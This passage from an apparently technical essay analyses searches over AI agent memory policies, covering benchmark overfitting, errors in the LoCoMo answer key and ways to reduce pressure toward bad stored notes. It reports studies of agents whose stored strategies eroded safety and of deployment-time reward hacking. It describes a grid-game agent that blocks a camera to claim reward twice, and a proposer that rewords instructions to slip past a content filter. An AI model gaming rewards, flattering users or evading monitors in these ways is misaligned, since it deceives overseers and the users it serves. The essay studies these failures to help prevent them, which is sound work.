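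This arrangement probably inflates the score less than it might seem, because a configuration with a few dozen settings can't store the answers to 1,986 questions. But it can fit the benchmark's conventions, such as short answers, exact wording and the mix of question types. Testing it on a new set of conversations would show how much of the gain depends on those conventions.

MSTAR separates its questions more carefully, since neither the proposer nor the selection step used the 100 test questions. But those questions are about the same ten conversations used in the search, and all 272 LoCoMo sessions are available as training sessions.

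The test therefore measures how well a program answers new questions about familiar people. Developers usually want to know how it will do with new users, and LoCoMo offers only ten examples for that purpose. Pan and colleagues checked the medical, legal and financial data for overlap and found little. For instance, no grading criterion appears word for word in the training material. They didn't report the same check for LoCoMo, but the winning LoCoMo program contains no copied phrases, so at least it hasn't memorized names from the conversations.

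### How lucky the best of 23 looks

Even without a shortcut, a search will overestimate its winner, because the candidate with the best score has usually been lucky as well as good. Suppose 23 programs all have a true accuracy of 40%, and a search tests each one on 60 separate questions. The standard error of each score is

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 60) = 0.063, or about 6 points

The largest of 23 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.93 standard deviations above the mean. The winner will therefore score about 52%, which is 12 points better than it really is. (Pan and colleagues' table of settings lists 32 to 60 fixed questions per search. With only 25, the winner would look about 19 points too good.)

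Real searches give every candidate the same questions, so an easy set raises all the scores together and doesn't affect who wins. Candidates also resemble each other, since many are edited copies of the same parent and make the same mistakes. If ρ is the correlation between two candidates' scores, the winner's expected advantage from luck shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ):

| Correlation between scores | How much better the winner looks than it is |
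|---|---|
| 0 | 12.2 points |
| 0.5 | 8.6 points |
| 0.8 | 5.5 points |

The shared part of the error remains in the reported score, but it is as likely to be negative as positive.

The example also assumes that all candidates have the same true accuracy. If their true accuracies varied as much as the noise, with a standard deviation of 6.3 points, and their errors were uncorrelated, the winner would score about 17 points above the average, and about half of that lead would reflect a real difference in accuracy. A search using noisy scores can therefore find a better candidate but overstate the improvement.

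Later rounds can compound the error. A program that does well on the fixed questions by luck is more likely to become a parent, and its descendants are tested on the same questions. Features that happen to suit those questions can accumulate even if the proposer never sees the questions.

MSTAR's published results show little sign of overfitting. Over five runs on the medical data questions, the winners averaged 0.392 on the fixed questions and 0.391 on the test. On the financial questions, the averages were 0.534 and 0.561. The test questions may be easier, which could hide some overfitting, but severe overfitting would normally produce a visible drop. There is some evidence that luck affected the choice of winner, since the medical run with the highest score on the fixed questions, 0.424, came third of five on the test.

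EVOLVEMEM has much less of this problem because it scores only eight configurations on nearly 2,000 questions. By the same calculation, luck would inflate the best configuration's score by less than two points.

### Moving a searched policy to another task

If a search has fitted a policy to one benchmark, the policy should do worse elsewhere. Pan and colleagues moved MSTAR's best programs between tasks in six combinations. In five, the transferred program did worse than the simple chunk-storing program that every search starts from. On each of the three target tasks, the program developed for that task did best.

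Pan and colleagues take this as evidence that each kind of task needs its own memory program, which is reasonable. There is no reason to expect a program that records where household objects are to help with legal questions, so poor transfer between such different tasks could result from either overfitting or useful specialization.

Transfer to a new benchmark of the same kind is a better test. On 20 questions from LongMemEval, the program developed on LoCoMo scored 0.372 and the simple program scored 0.278. If the scores of these two programs differ from question to question about as much as those of MSTAR and Mem0 do on LoCoMo, the gap is about twice its standard error. This suggests that the program developed on LoCoMo does something that helps with remembering conversations in general, but 20 questions are too few to be confident.

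EVOLVEMEM's configuration from the LoCoMo search scored 54.3% on the other memory benchmark, MemBench, without further tuning, while the best rival system scored 57.1%. Liu and colleagues describe the result as effective transfer, but they give no MemBench score for the weak starting configuration, so it's unclear whether tuning on LoCoMo helped or hurt performance on MemBench.

The transfer figures also don't fit the sample size. The main MemBench comparison used 28 samples, and no whole number of correct answers out of 28 gives either 54.3% or the 79.2% that the system reached after further tuning on MemBench. Each figure must come from a different set of questions, an average over several runs, or a mistake.

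The configuration's LoCoMo score did rise from 0.543 to 0.593 after that further tuning on another benchmark, which favours transfer. A configuration that had mainly fitted LoCoMo's peculiarities would have been more likely to lose points on LoCoMo. The gain suggests that the first search stopped before finding some generally useful settings.

### Errors in LoCoMo's answer key

A search can also fit a benchmark's mistakes. In an audit of LoCoMo, penfieldlabs counted 99 errors of several kinds. One reference answer identifies a car as a Ferrari 488 GTB, but the conversation mentions only "this beauty" and the photo's caption describes a red sports car. The model name appears only in a hidden field that the dataset's creators used to search for stock photos. In another case, a speaker says "last Saturday" on a Thursday, and the answer key gives Sunday's date. Another 24 questions attribute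 a statement to the wrong person.

The error in the Ferrari question lowers every candidate's score equally, so it doesn't change which one wins. The 24 questions about the wrong person are more worrying because a policy that ignores who said what could be marked correct on them, and getting credit for all 24 would add 1.2 points to an average over 1,986 questions. EVOLVEMEM's entity swap does ignore names, but nobody has checked whether this raises its score.

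A proposer that reads the answer key might also learn a wrong rule from an error in the key. If a correct answer of "Saturday" is marked as a mistake, the proposer could change the rule for converting relative dates. In the dentist example, the agent might then save the appointment under the wrong day. This would be a shortcut in what the agent writes, but there are no published reports of a search producing one.

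Some researchers use a language model as the judge instead of token F1, which introduces other errors. Penfieldlabs wrote a deliberately wrong answer to each of the 1,540 questions and had GPT-4o-mini grade them using prompts from published evaluations. It accepted 62.8% of the wrong answers. It caught about 89% of specific errors, such as a wrong name or date, but accepted nearly two thirds of the vague wrong answers on the right topic. A search that used this judge would tend to favour vague answers. MSTAR's LoCoMo search avoided this problem because it used token F1 to select programs.

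AutoMem's developer found an error in the opposite direction. The evaluator looked for dates in the questions instead of the answers, so the system scored 22% on questions about time. After a correction, it scored 92%. A search using the faulty evaluator would have targeted a weakness the system didn't have.

### Shortcuts in what the agent saves

Nearly all the shortcuts found in searched memory systems affect how the agent answers. One is a borderline case of a shortcut in what the agent saves, and there are no clear cases.

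The safety notes that MSTAR's medical programs save are the borderline case. The proposer could infer what graders look for from the failed answers it read, and have the agent record it. But medical professionals wrote the grading criteria to describe a good answer, so a note that helps the agent mention an urgent symptom is what the designers wanted, even if the agent saves it because a grader will check. Saving phrases that satisfy the criteria without helping the patient would be a shortcut, and the published description isn't detailed enough to rule this out.

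The low count partly reflects where people have looked. EVOLVEMEM's search hardly changes what the agent saves, so it had little opportunity to find shortcuts there. Pan and colleagues examined the text of programs but don't report examining the entries agents wrote with them. Answering shortcuts are also easier to find because they usually appear as a line in a prompt, while a shortcut in writing may be visible only after someone reads many entries and asks what each is for.

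### Safety in agents that build up their own memory

Agents whose memory policy is fixed but whose store grows as they work provide clearer evidence that stored entries can have unwanted effects. Researchers call this kind of harmful drift "misevolution". *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes how it can happen when an agent saves interactions that received good feedback and later retrieves similar ones to guide new decisions. The feedback here selects individual entries, whereas an outer-loop search selects whole policies.

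In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), Shao, Ren and colleagues had a coding agent fix ordinary software bugs for three rounds and condense what it had learned into strategies. They then asked it to write malicious code, and it was less safe with those strategies in its prompt than without them. The bug-fixing score did not reward compliance with malicious requests, so the drop in safety was a side effect of the stored strategies.

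Shao and colleagues also report what they call deployment-time reward hacking, in which memories of past success lead an agent to pursue good feedback in unwanted ways. This is closer to a true shortcut in memory. Without memory, the models showed no unsafe behaviour in these tests. In one experiment, safety held steady until round 60 and then collapsed, which suggests that a few bad experiences can matter more than gradual accumulation. A search that scores each candidate over a short series of tasks could easily miss such a collapse.

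*MemEvoBench* (2026) gives more direct evidence that the entries are responsible. It asked the same questions with and without memory stores built to represent an agent that had already drifted. Attacks succeeded much less often without the stores, and the pattern was similar with A-MEM, a more realistic memory system. Because the benchmark supplied the stores, the results show what bad entries can do but not how often an agent would write them.

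*TAME* (2026) measures the change over time. Agents worked through harmless problems in mathematics, science and tool use and saved strategies from them. The researchers then froze the memory and measured the share of acceptable responses on tests of safety, privacy and similar qualities. On tool use, the scores for three existing memory systems were:

| | Qwen3-32B, before | Qwen3-32B, after | GPT-5.2, before | GPT-5.2, after |
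|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | 0.645 | 0.503 | 0.711 | 0.607 |
| Memento | 0.558 | 0.547 | 0.672 | 0.547 |
| ReasoningBank | 0.673 | 0.575 | 0.733 | 0.583 |

All six scores fell. Science scores also fell, mostly by less, while mathematics scores barely changed and sometimes rose. Even after the decline in science, all three systems scored above the 0.607 that GPT-5.2 scored there with no memory system.

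The paper attributes the decline in safety to "toxic shortcuts", meaning unsafe strategies that agents keep because they raise the task score. Its results on tool use don't fit this explanation well. In five of the six cases, the agent with memory also did worse on these tasks than the same model without it. If the stored strategies were shortcuts to a higher score, the score should have risen. Irrelevant or confusing entries could explain both declines. A useful control would be to fill the store with strategies chosen at random, regardless of their success, and check whether safety falls by as much.

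None of these four studies searches over memory policies, so they don't show that an outer loop would make the problem worse. It could if it favoured policies that save whatever earned a high score. MemEvolve and ALMA both select on task success, and neither includes safety in its score.

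## Changing what is searched or scored to reduce the pressure

Cross-session pressure needs a route from an agent's notes to a later score, and a search that can change the notes in response. A developer can weaken the pressure by cutting either one, or let the search run and filter what comes out. Researchers have tried only some of these measures on memory systems:

| Measure | What it removes | Tried on memory systems? |
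|---|---|---|
| Search only how the store is read | Later scores' influence on the writing | Nearly, in EVOLVEMEM |
| Score notes inside the writing session | Later scores altogether | No, only on other tasks |
| Let candidates read each other's stores | A writer's gain from its own notes | No, only on simple learners |
| Restrict the form of entries | Some kinds of entry | For code, but not for the purpose of entries |
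| Review evolved programs | Programs that people reject | Yes, in ALMA, but not as an experiment |
| Penalize unwanted entries in the final choice | Finalists with bad entries | Held-out tests yes, penalties no |

### Search only how the store is read

The simplest measure is to keep the code and prompts that write, merge and delete entries fixed, and to search only over retrieval and answering. Scores from later sessions then can't affect how entries are written, but they can still affect which ones are retrieved. If the fixed code and prompts sometimes save advice to the model in later sessions, the search may settle on settings that retrieve that advice.

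EVOLVEMEM comes close to this, except for targeted re-extraction, which adds entries for keywords the proposer finds missing from the store. If the first extraction missed the dentist's appointment, the failed question about it could lead the system to add an entry. Later scores then influence the store more directly than they do through selection between candidates, since one question leads to one entry. The guard restores only the earlier settings, not the earlier store, so it doesn't remove the added entry.

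A developer could disable this route and keep a similar check that EVOLVEMEM runs during the first extraction. That check takes its keywords from the conversation instead of failed questions, so it can fill gaps without information from later scores.

Freezing the writer also preserves the effects of any earlier tuning. EVOLVEMEM's fixed extraction prompt lists pets' names, gifts, hobbies, book titles and absolute dates as details to extract. If its developers added any of these items after seeing which benchmark questions failed, the frozen prompt already reflects cross-session pressure.

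The drawback of searching only over retrieval settings is that no setting can find facts missing from the store. On the MemBench questions that test robustness, EVOLVEMEM with GPT-4o got 4 of 8 right, while MemoryBank, an older system, got 6. Liu and colleagues traced the weakness to questions whose facts were missing from the store, though eight questions are too few to measure the loss.

A search over whole programs could freeze the writer too, if the code has clear divisions. In *MESH-HARNESS*, Shang, Huo and colleagues (2026) split an agent's code into five or seven slots with fixed interfaces, start with ten implementations for each slot, and search over combinations. In their text tasks, one of the seven slots maintains the stored examples. A developer could put a single approved implementation in that slot and search over the other six, though Shang and colleagues didn't try this.

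We can't tell from their results how much it would lower performance. When they stopped adding revised implementations to any slot, the text score fell from 56.3 to 51.2. But the winning text program used only implementations from the initial pools, so the drop can't be due to the final program lacking revisions. Testing the revisions may have led the search to a better combination, or the difference may be partly luck.

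### Score notes in the session where the agent writes them

A developer could instead have a person or another model rate each note as the agent writes it. A candidate's score would be the average rating of its notes, and later sessions could not affect that score.

In the dentist example, a judge that checks only accuracy would give full marks to "three weeks from today, at three", which is true on the day it is written but misleading later. A judge that checks relevance to the session might prefer no note at all, because the session was about an email. The judge also has to consider whether a note will be useful in later sessions.

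Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", around this idea. The reward for an action is

r = r_I + r_A

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Training maximizes r for the present step only, and the overseer makes the estimate without observing what the action leads to. Applied to memory, a judge would rate the entry with the calendar date highly because the user will probably ask about the appointment, whether or not anyone ever does.

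This isn't cross-session pressure under the causal test, because emptying the store after every session wouldn't change any rating. The notes can still help later sessions, but only in ways that the judge foresees and approves. An entry about which replies earn praise would need the judge's approval when the judge first reads it.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the present approval, so a search could favour notes that only look useful to the judge. They also prove that MONA loses no usefulness if the approval equals the exact value of the best possible future behaviour. How much it loses in practice therefore depends on how well the judge predicts future value, and a real judge will undervalue some notes that turn out to matter. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, whose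 faults developers can probably still detect and patch.

An experiment on a small grid game illustrates the problem of an imperfect judge. The agent should push one box into a hole, but it can also block a camera and collect the reward twice. In the original results, agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning cheated 91.5% of the time. Agents trained with MONA and a perfect overseer never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the perfect overseer with a trained model. The best version never cheated either, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes the shortfall to too little training, since this version trained for 1,536 steps, against about a million in the original.

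A compromise is to credit the agent with results from the next few sessions and use approval for anything later. Crediting the dentist's entry with the answer in session 9 would require a window of eight sessions, and any praise from the user in those sessions would also count. In the grid game, longer windows made cheating more likely.

No published memory search appears to score notes by approval alone.

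### Choosing the judge by later scores

An outer loop that chooses the judge by later-session scores can bring the pressure back. Suppose a developer writes two prompts for the judge, one asking for accuracy and another that also asks for calendar dates. The developer runs a separate search with each, tests the two winning memory prompts on later sessions, and gets scores of 0.54 and 0.64. If the developer keeps the second judge because of its higher score, they have selected the date rule for its effect on later answers, even though no individual rating used a later answer.

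The pressure that returns is weaker than before, because a choice between two judges carries only one bit of information and can pass on only habits that a judge recognizes and rewards. The pressure would grow if a proposer kept rewriting the judge's prompt after reading failed questions.

Farquhar and colleagues rank six ways of constructing approval by how much they depend on outcomes. In the safest, the overseer predicts how it would finish the task itself and approves actions that would help it do so. In the least safe, the overseer watches the whole episode and rewards the result, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. Repeatedly choosing judges by benchmark score moves approval towards the unsafe end. Their loan experiment, in which a frozen model's decisions supplied the approval, suggests that problems can arise well before approval reaches that end.

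A benchmark can also influence a judge model through its training data, without any outer loop. LoCoMo has been public since 2024, and a judge trained on its questions might rate notes by whether they would help answer those questions.

To avoid the outer-loop problem, a developer could choose the judge by how closely its ratings match those of people who have read only the writing session. The developer would then run the multi-session benchmark once, at the end, and not act on the result. This would give up the easiest way to discover that a judge has poor foresight.

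### Let candidates read each other's stores

Context swapping, the rotation that kept simple learners myopic in two of the three tests by Krueger and colleagues, could also break the link between what a candidate writes and its own later score. Each candidate would write its own store but answer questions from a store that another candidate wrote. Nobody appears to have tried this on memory systems.

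Take prompts A and B from the earlier example, where only B has the rule about calendar dates. If both read equally well, the score depends only on who wrote the store:

| | Store written by A | Store written by B |
|---|---|---|
| A answers | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| B answers | 0.54 | 0.64 |

When each candidate reads its own store, B wins by 10 points. After a swap, A scores 0.64 with the help of B's dates and B scores 0.54 using A's notes, so the search keeps A. With only two candidates, swapping reverses the pressure to write useful notes.

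The reversal shrinks as the number of candidates, N, grows. If each candidate reads a randomly chosen store from the other N − 1, a good writer's expected score is 0.10/(N − 1) lower than a poor writer's, because the good writer can never draw its own store. The gap is 5 points with three candidates and about half a point with 23. If every candidate answers from every store, including its own, the gap disappears and A and B both average 0.59.

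At that point, the search no longer favours candidates that keep useful notes. If the score also includes a small penalty for tokens, B's longer entries lower its score, and the search moves towards candidates that save nothing. All the scores would then be low, but a candidate that resumed taking notes would incur the whole penalty for them and share the benefit with its rivals. Swapping removes the incentive to record the dentist's appointment as well as the incentive to record what flatters the user.

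There are also two practical obstacles. First, the original method needs more environments than there are steps between selections. MemEvolve runs 60 tasks per round, so it would need more than 60 stores, but it compares only three designs. With three stores in rotation, each design would return to its own store every third task. Second, the candidates would need a common format, but each of MSTAR's programs defines its own fields.

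Swapping may be more useful as a measurement. Pairing every writer with every reader shows how much of each candidate's score comes from writing and how much from reading. A developer could then select for reading alone, and check the best writers' notes by hand to see why they help.

### Limit what an entry can contain

A developer could also require a common format for entries that allows only a date, a person and a fact, and reject advice to the later model or remarks about how the user reacted. The search would still favour whichever permitted entries raise later scores, but it would have fewer kinds of entry to choose from.

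The format has to be narrow to make much difference. EVOLVEMEM sorts entries into six types, including preferences and procedural knowledge. "This user rates replies higher when they contain praise" would qualify as a preference, and advice to the later model could qualify as procedural knowledge. Banning both types would also exclude the user's taste in food and strategies like those ALMA's agents saved for Baba Is AI.

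Existing searches, including MSTAR by Pan and colleagues, restrict the code but not what the memory entries are for. Shang and colleagues, for example, check which capabilities a module uses, the form of its output and how it handles stored state. Their search allows the proposer up to 20 attempts per module and gives it the reason each earlier attempt failed.

That feedback is sensible for broken code but risky for a content filter. If the filter rejects any instruction containing the word "praise", the proposer may instead write an instruction to take notes on "the tone this user responds to". Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to breeding antibiotic-resistant bacteria, although they add that gradient descent generally learns more from the same data than evolutionary selection does. A developer could withhold the reasons for content rejections from the proposer,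 but more attempts would then fail.

### Review the programs and the entries

The human inspection of ALMA's designs was a precaution, not an experiment, so it gives no estimate of how many bad designs a reviewer would catch. Xiong and colleagues also ran all the generated code in a sandbox, which keeps it away from outside systems but doesn't affect what the agent writes in its notes.

Review doesn't change what the search favours. If it happens only at the end, reviewers can reject the winner, but the runner-up may have inherited the same instruction from a shared parent. Reviewing every candidate before it can become a parent would prevent this. For ALMA, which produced 43 designs for each of four games, that would mean reading 172 programs.

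Reviewers also need to know what to look for. Pan and colleagues designed their scan of MSTAR's programs to find leaked answers and copied phrases, and it wouldn't flag an instruction to record what pleases the user. An instruction to save "useful" facts looks harmless, so reviewers should also read a sample of the entries it produces.

### Penalize unwanted entries in the final choice

A developer can also leave the search alone and choose among its best candidates with a different score:

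final score = later success − λ × share of unwanted entries

Suppose one finalist succeeds 64% of the time and 8% of its entries are unwanted, while another succeeds 62% of the time and 1% of its entries are unwanted. With λ = 0.5, their final scores are 0.60 and 0.615, so the developer picks the second, giving up two percentage points of success for fewer unwanted entries.

This test should use conversations that weren't used in the search. The published result should come from a third set, because the test used to pick the winner also overstates its performance. Xiong et al. and Shang et al. both test their final programs on held-out tasks, but they score task performance and don't penalize unwanted entries.

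Applying the penalty only to the final choice, rather than in every round, gives the search little opportunity to find entries that escape the detector, because a choice among five finalists carries at most 2.3 bits of information.

The formula barely penalizes harmful entries when they are rare. EVOLVEMEM extracts about 900 entries from a single LoCoMo conversation. If one entry in a thousand were harmful, the ten conversations together would produce about nine, and the formula would subtract only 0.0005 for them. For serious cases, a single confirmed entry should disqualify the candidate. If every finalist has the same problem, the developer has to change the search itself.
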